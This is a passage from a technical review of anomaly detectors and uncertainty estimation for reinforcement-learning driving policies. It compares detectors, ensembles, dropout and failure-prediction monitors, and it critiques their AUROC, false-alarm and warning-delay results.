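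One real detector in OOD-RL-Bench behaved much like this. It measures how quickly a run diverges from similar normal runs, and its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 under the matched comparison. Its AUROC was still 0.812 when Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of normal runs as faulty, although nothing had happened in them.

Before-and-after comparisons can also make a detector look worse than it is. Haider and colleagues found that several detectors scored well below 0.5 on the pole-balancing task. They explain that the pole moves unusually at the start of each run, before the policy steadies it, so the normal part looked more novel than the disturbed part.

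This problem may affect the results for DEEDEE, a much cheaper detector that Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, developed from DEXTER. It keeps the isolation forests but uses just two statistics for each state variable. One is the average over the last ten steps. The other measures how close the latest value x is to the earlier ones:

similarity = c · exp(−Σᵢ (x − xᵢ)² / σ²)

where c and σ are settings. The average responds to a steady shift, and the similarity responds to a change in how much the signal varies. Aljaafari and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points with about 1/600 of the computation. The speed claim roughly matches their training times of 2 seconds for DEEDEE and 20 minutes for DEXTER. PEDM took 4 minutes, so the saving over PEDM is closer to a factor of 110.

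The accuracy claim is weaker. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with correlated noise in the observations, but in their table PEDM did better in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. PEDM was also ahead, mostly by a wide margin, in four of five tests with severe changes to the dynamics of a simulated reaching arm, which are closer to the problem of ice.

On the pushing arm, DEEDEE also scored 0.84 or 0.85 for every minor disturbance, at least as high as for the severe version of the same disturbance. The minor disturbances were the 1% changes that had almost no effect on the policies in Haider and colleagues' tests. A detector of changed dynamics should detect a large change more easily than a tiny one, so DEEDEE may have responded largely to the normal course of a run, in which the arm starts to move and then settles. Matched-time comparisons could have tested this explanation,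 but Aljaafari and colleagues did not use them.

### Predicting transitions backwards

A large prediction error can mean that the dynamics have changed, or only that the transition is hard to predict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two with a second model that works backwards, from the next state to the previous one. Their score starts from the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods:

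i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

where q_f is the forward model and q_r the reverse one. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out. The detector measures how far i departs from its normal value at that step of a run, and averages the result over 20 steps.

Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each and matched-time comparisons throughout. The new detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. But a control version without the reverse model did just as well. The AUROC difference of 0.002 in its favour was small enough to be chance, and it raised its alarm about two steps sooner. They therefore recommend the simpler version.

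The high score came from other parts of the design. In tests at medium severity, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC and delayed the alarm by four steps. Adjusting for the normal score at each step of a run added 0.009 and shortened the delay by 16 steps. The second improvement would be hard to transfer to a car, because a lander is usually near the ground by a certain step, while a car could be doing almost anything 30 seconds into a journey.

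The four faults included in the averages were noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck control. The averages leave out faults that change the dynamics, as ice does, because those faults did not meet the study's requirements in every environment. Results varied widely for faults that change movement only when the policy takes a certain action. The new detector scored about 0.90 in a simple video game, where PEDM scored 0.60, but no detector scored above 0.65 on a swinging two-part arm.

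### False alarms per hour and metres before an alarm

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a detector in a car must use a single threshold. Most detectors in the 15-way comparison flagged about 5% of readings in normal runs. At ten readings a second, that is 1,800 flagged readings an hour. Even if these came in clusters of 20, there would be 90 separate alarms an hour.

Such a low threshold also makes the delays look short. The new detector raised its first alarm 11 steps after a fault on average, and PEDM after 12.5. A detector that flagged 5% of readings at random would take about 20 steps, so some of these early alarms may be false alarms that happened to follow the fault. With the much higher threshold in OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM took 272 steps, though on different faults. At ten steps a second and motorway speed, a vehicle would travel about 31 metres during PEDM's shorter delay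 and 680 metres during the longer one.

Detectors with the same AUROC can also have very different delays, depending on how they combine their readings. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95, its scores follow a bell curve with the same spread before and after the fault, and successive readings are independent. The next table compares an alarm triggered by any single high reading with a cumulative sum tuned to a fault of this size. The figures for the cumulative sum use a standard approximation.

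| Average time between false alarms | Delay with single readings | Delay with a cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 23 readings, 57 m | 4 readings, 10 m |
| 1,000 hours | about 1,060 readings, 2.6 km | 6 or 7 readings, 16 m |

In practice, cumulative sums would do worse, because successive errors are rarely independent. If the model does not account for the road's slope, its predictions on a long hill will all be wrong in the same direction, and the sum will grow as if the brakes had failed. Engineers therefore cannot rely on an AUROC from short simulated runs alone and need to measure false alarms over long stretches of ordinary driving that include hills, heavy loads and worn tyres.

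Whether a delay is acceptable depends on what the car can still do when the alarm comes. A car that first brakes on black ice 60 metres from a queue of traffic cannot stop in time, even if the alarm is immediate. If it first brakes on the ice gently, on an empty stretch, an alarm two seconds later still leaves time to slow down before the next queue.

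## Measuring uncertainty inside the policy instead

A detector that hands over control at a threshold has no effect until its score crosses that threshold. Suppose a vehicle approaches a pedestrian on an electric scooter, which the policy's training data never included, and the novelty score climbs for two seconds before it crosses the threshold. The policy drives as usual for those two seconds, and then the fallback controller brakes hard. Lütjens and colleagues object that such switches are abrupt and propose that the policy measure its own uncertainty about each action. The policy could then give the scooter more room as soon as its predictions became uncertain, and might never need the fallback.

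Measuring uncertainty inside the policy gives up some advantages of a separate detector. A different team can build the detector, test it on its own and keep it when engineers retrain the policy. It can also use a different sensor or type of model, so it will not necessarily make the same errors as the policy. An uncertainty estimate from inside the policy comes from the same networks and data as the actions, so a single fault can produce both a wrong action and a low uncertainty estimate for it. A separate detector can still fail along with the policy, though, for example if both use the same dirty camera.

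### Five networks that predict collisions

In the experiment by Lütjens and colleagues, a simulated vehicle has to reach a goal without hitting a moving pedestrian. The vehicle receives the pedestrian's position, velocity and size, and considers 11 headings at each step. A neural network uses recent observations to predict the probability of a collision for each heading. The vehicle drives a batch of episodes, records which ones ended in a collision, retrains the network and drives again. This lets the network learn how pedestrians react to the vehicle, which was unnecessary for Richter and Roy's robot because its obstacles did not move.

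One network gives only one probability per heading, so Lütjens and colleagues use two methods to get a spread of predictions. The first is bootstrapping, which Haider and colleagues also used for their dynamics models. Five networks start from different random values and train on different samples of the recorded episodes, so their predictions tend to differ in rare situations.

The second method, dropout, randomly switches off units of a network. Engineers normally use it only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on a few units. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that leaving it on after training gives an approximate measure of model uncertainty, because the same input then produces a slightly different output each time. Here each unit has a 30% chance of being off, and the vehicle runs each of the five networks 20 times. The resulting 100 predictions took 32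 milliseconds on a small cloud server without a graphics processor.

Let p̄(u) be the average of the 100 collision probabilities for heading u, v(u) their variance, and t(u) the estimated time to the goal. The vehicle chooses the heading with the lowest cost:

cost(u) = 200 v(u) + 25 p̄(u) + 2 t(u)

Suppose the direct route and a detour both have an average collision probability of 0.1. The direct route takes 5 seconds and has a variance of 0.04, while the detour takes 7 seconds and has a variance of 0.01. Without the variance term, the direct route scores 12.5 and the detour 16.5, so the vehicle takes the direct route because its score is lower. Adding the variance term raises the scores to 20.5 and 18.5, and the vehicle takes the detour. It avoids the more uncertain route without an alarm or a change of controller.

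These weights can also favour a certain collision over an uncertain one. If all 100 predictions give a heading a collision probability of 1, the variance is zero and the first two terms add up to 25. If 20 predictions give another heading a probability of 1 and the other 80 give it a probability of 0, the variance is 0.16 and the two terms add up to 37. A vehicle with only these two options, and similar times to the goal, would choose the first heading.

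The variance weight rises steadily from −50,000 at the start of training to 200 at the end. The negative starting value rewards the vehicle for trying uncertain headings. In a difficult test with a static obstacle, a vehicle trained with a constant weight collided in 80% of runs because it did not explore ways around the obstacle. The rising weight lowered the collision rate.

### Higher uncertainty with faulty sensors

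Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle among cooperative pedestrians and then altered its observations in four ways. They added random noise to the pedestrian's position and velocity, dropped 20% of observations, hid the velocity, or hid the position. They measured uncertainty as the sum of the variances over all 11 headings. The variance of a set of probabilities is at most 0.25, when half are 0 and half are 1, so the sum is at most 2.75.

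| Observations | Mean uncertainty | Share of maximum | Collisions compared with a vehicle that ignores uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | 13% | Similar |
| Noise added | 0.820 | 30% | Fewer |
| 20% dropped | 1.93 | 70% | Similar |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | 50% | Fewer |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | 88% | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four conditions, but the size of the rise did not predict the benefit of accounting for it. Dropped observations caused the second-largest increase and almost no change in collisions, although the vehicle that ignored uncertainty took longer to reach the goal. Noise caused the smallest increase, but the uncertainty-aware vehicle had fewer collisions in that condition.

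With the position hidden, the networks disagreed strongly about almost every heading. Steering around uncertain regions can hardly explain why collisions fell in this condition, because those regions lay in nearly every direction. Perhaps the large variance term outweighed the incentive to move toward the goal and kept the vehicle off the direct route, where it would have met the pedestrian.

The experiment does not test the objection to abrupt switching, because the baseline was the same kind of vehicle with the variance weight set to zero, not one with an external detector and a fallback controller. All four changes were sensor faults, and a simple separate check could detect some of them, such as a missing position.

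### Pedestrians who do not cooperate

Lütjens and colleagues also replaced the cooperative pedestrians with uncooperative ones, the case that motivated their work. The uncertainty did not rise significantly, so a vehicle like this would have given the scooter no extra room for being novel.

They offer two explanations. First, uncooperative pedestrians may not be new to the networks. Cooperative pedestrians also walk straight ahead while far from the vehicle, so the networks have seen this movement many times and may handle it correctly. Second, dropout tends to be overconfident, as Ian Osband and colleagues had found earlier.

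The first explanation is more convincing for a distant pedestrian than for a close one, since a cooperative pedestrian would turn before a collision. It also implies that the vehicle copes well with uncooperative pedestrians, so collisions should stay about as rare as in training, whereas they should increase if the networks are overconfident. Lütjens and colleagues report no collision rate for this test, so both explanations remain possible. A separate detector that predicts the pedestrian's next position could flag the missing turn, but only after the pedestrian should have turned.

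### A lorry that checks each manoeuvre

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, tried measuring a policy's own uncertainty in simulation. The policy drives a 16-metre lorry and trailer on a one-way, three-lane motorway, among 25 cars with desired speeds between 15 and 35 metres per second. Once a second it chooses one of ten actions. Nine of them keep the speed or change it slightly while staying in the lane or changing lanes, and the tenth is hard braking.

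Ten networks estimate the Q-value of each action. An ordinary ensemble can agree in an unfamiliar state simply because its members extrapolate in the same way. To prevent this, Hoel and colleagues give each network a *randomised prior*, a second network with random parameters that never change:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + 50 pₖ(s, a)

In network k, fₖ is the part that learns and pₖ is the fixed prior. Suppose that in a familiar state the priors of two networks contribute 30 and −20 points. If the correct value is 80, training adjusts the learning parts to 50 and 100, so both networks output 80. In an unfamiliar state the priors might contribute −10 and −5. The learning parts have not been trained to compensate there. If they still output 50 and 100, the totals are 40 and 95, and this disagreement shows that the state is unfamiliar.

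The measure of disagreement is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the ten Q-values divided by their mean:

c(s, a) = σ(s, a) / μ(s, a)

After about four million training steps, the uncertainty value for the chosen action settled at around 0.01 in ordinary traffic, so Hoel and colleagues set the safety threshold at 0.02. The lorry takes the action with the highest average Q-value among those whose uncertainty is below the threshold. If there are none, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 metres per second squared as a backup.

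Dividing by the mean makes the test stricter for actions with low values. An action worth 80 points passes if the standard deviation is below 1.6, but an action worth 20 points passes only if it is below 0.4. The threshold can therefore reject an action because its value is low, even if the networks' estimates of that value are close together.

### Oncoming, stopped and speeding vehicles

When Hoel and colleagues placed oncoming vehicles on the one-way road, a situation far outside the training data, the coefficient of variation exceeded 0.2, ten times the threshold. They do not report whether the backup action prevented collisions in this test, and braking in the lane would not by itself get the lorry out of an oncoming vehicle's way.

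The reported collisions come from two less extreme situations. In one, a car stands still in the lorry's lane 300 metres ahead, and slower traffic blocks the next lane. A policy from a standard single-network method braked too late and hit the car. The ensemble also gave its highest Q-value to keeping the current speed, which would have caused a crash. But its uncertainty exceeded the threshold as soon as the stationary car came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the lorry braked in time. The lorry needed 78 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, so a simple rule to brake for any stationary object within 150 metres would also have worked.

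In the other situation, a slow vehicle blocks the lorry while a car approaches from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The single-network policy pulled out and caused a collision. The ensemble also ranked the lane change highest, but the uncertainty of that action was above 0.025. Staying in the lane and braking gently had an uncertainty of about 0.015, so the lorry did that until the car had passed, then overtook. The ensemble avoided one dangerous action without giving up control, which an alarm for the whole scene could not have done. However, a slightly higher threshold might have allowed the lane change.

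A lower threshold would make the lorry brake more often in ordinary traffic, and Hoel and colleagues do not report how often it brakes there at a threshold of 0.02. They switched the safety rule off during the ordinary test episodes. The ensemble took 72 hours to train, compared with 36 for the single network.

### Gradual responses

The lorry responded to the stationary car by switching abruptly at a threshold, even though its uncertainty estimate came from inside the policy. Where engineers measure uncertainty and how the vehicle responds to it are separate choices. A vehicle could slow gradually as an external novelty score rises, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but a single score for the whole scene doesn't indicate which way to steer. To guide steering, a separate model would have to score each possible action, as an ensemble of dynamics models could.

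Hoel and colleagues suggest replacing the hard threshold with a continuous measure of confidence:

confidence = 1 − (c − c_min) / (c_safe − c_min)

With c_min at 0.01 and c_safe at 0.02, an action with an uncertainty of 0.015 has a confidence of 0.5. A more advanced safety function would have to turn this number into a response. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) takes a similar approach. An ensemble predicts the range of possible returns, and the ensemble's uncertainty continuously adjusts a slack term, the amount by which a controller may relax a constraint.

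*Centaur* (2025) gives some evidence that hard switches to a fallback plan lower the driving score. It tested several internal measures of uncertainty as triggers, and the score fell with every one. The measure that identified the most failures (62.8%) also triggered the fallback most often, and it led to a lower score than a measure that identified fewer. The scores fell because the fallback was conservative. If the score follows the NAVSIM formula, a car that makes no progress but otherwise drives perfectly gets 0.58, so a lower score does not mean that the fallback caused more collisions.

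### Internal uncertainty against an autoencoder

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco compared the two approaches directly in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Their external monitor was SelfOracle, the autoencoder from an earlier section. According to *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

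The comparison used 265 failures of steering networks in a simulator. The networks had learned by imitation in sunny weather. Some failed in rain, snow, fog or darkness, and others failed in sunshine because Grewal and colleagues' benchmark includes networks with deliberate faults. For each monitor, the score was

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

where P is the share of alarms that preceded a failure and R is the share of failures that the monitor predicted. The table gives the score as a percentage, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead. ThirdEye is a monitor based on the steering network's saliency maps.

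| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 samples | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

SelfOracle did worst with the faulty networks, as expected from its design, because the sunny images were familiar and the fault was in the driving. In extreme weather it beat both dropout and the ensemble of five. Dropout and SelfOracle did almost equally well on average, so among the internal methods only ensembles had a clear advantage over SelfOracle.

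Warnings were less reliable the earlier they had to come. Three seconds before a failure, which Grewal and colleagues consider enough time to avoid it at 30 miles an hour, the ensemble of 50 scored 84 and SelfOracle 61. The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle.

The F₃ score gives little weight to false alarms. In extreme weather, the ensemble of five scored 87 even though only 42% of its alarms preceded a failure. Grewal and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each monitor after seeing the results. Their benchmark includes only three simulations of normal driving for measuring false alarms.

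The ensembles also seem not to have been inside the policy. The recorded drives came from earlier work, and Grewal and colleagues trained new networks to calculate the uncertainty, so the ensembles seem to have scored images from drives steered by other networks, some of them faulty. If so, they were separate monitors like the autoencoder, but made of healthy steering networks. This would explain their success with faulty networks, whose mistakes they did not share. It would also suggest that a separate monitor works better when trained to steer than when trained only to reproduce images.

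### Monitors for newer driving networks

In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that monitors with internal access have an advantage. Their monitor uses a driving network's internal features for other road users, the car itself and the map. It learned from recorded failures to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a traffic-sign or red-light violation, or a departure from the route. It predicts failure rather than measuring the network's uncertainty.

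In closed-loop tests of three driving networks in CARLA, the monitor's AUROC was 0.833, 0.868 and 0.853. The best competing method, which measures how much the car's recent plans and controls change from moment to moment, scored 0.715, 0.751 and 0.810.

Advani and colleagues got a different result for VAD, one of the same three networks. Adding VAD's internal planning features to their external monitor, which also learned from failures, gave no improvement. The gain that Liang and colleagues report may therefore come partly from training on failures, which the monitors they compared theirs with do not appear to have had. The tests also differed, since Advani and colleagues tested VAD in open loop. Both studies count only predictable failures as success, and neither shows how well a monitor works in kinds of situations absent from its training. In Advani and colleagues' data, the novelty of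 VAD's internal camera features predicted bad plans no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.500.

The number of failures preceded by an alarm is harder to interpret. When Liang and colleagues allowed false alarms in 5% of frames, their monitor warned before 50% of failures with the first network, about the same as the rival monitor. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random would flag at least one of the 40 frames before 87% of failures. Real alarms come in clusters, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a single flagged frame before a failure is weak evidence of a useful warning.

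### Dropout in a policy trained by reinforcement learning

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, measured dropout uncertainty in a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their measure combines the spread of five estimates of the situation's value with the disagreement between five choices of action. During training, half of the simulated drivers earned an extra reward for making their neighbours more uncertain, so that the others would practise difficult situations.

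They sorted 113,000 simulated drives, all on Waymo maps kept out of training, into ten equal groups by the policy's uncertainty. The policy collided, left the road or failed to finish in 1.01% of drives in the lowest group and 14.96% in the highest. The overall failure rate was about 3.6%, so the highest group contained roughly two fifths of all failures. An alarm that went off for every drive in that group would still be false 85% of the time. The drives were grouped as wholes, so the result does not show that uncertainty rises early enough for the policy to react.

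Measuring uncertainty inside the policy can make it drive worse. Adding dropout without the special training lowered the driving score from 99.29% to 98.50%, while the full method raised it to 99.41%. An external detector avoids this problem because engineers can add it without changing the policy.

Marvi and colleagues also converted the uncertainty into a probability of failure. The average gap between predicted and observed failure rates was 1.4 percentage points, which is substantial when only about 3.6% of drives fail. They checked these probabilities only on Waymo's maps. They also ran the policy on two unfamiliar datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, but did not report whether its uncertainty rose there or still predicted its failures.
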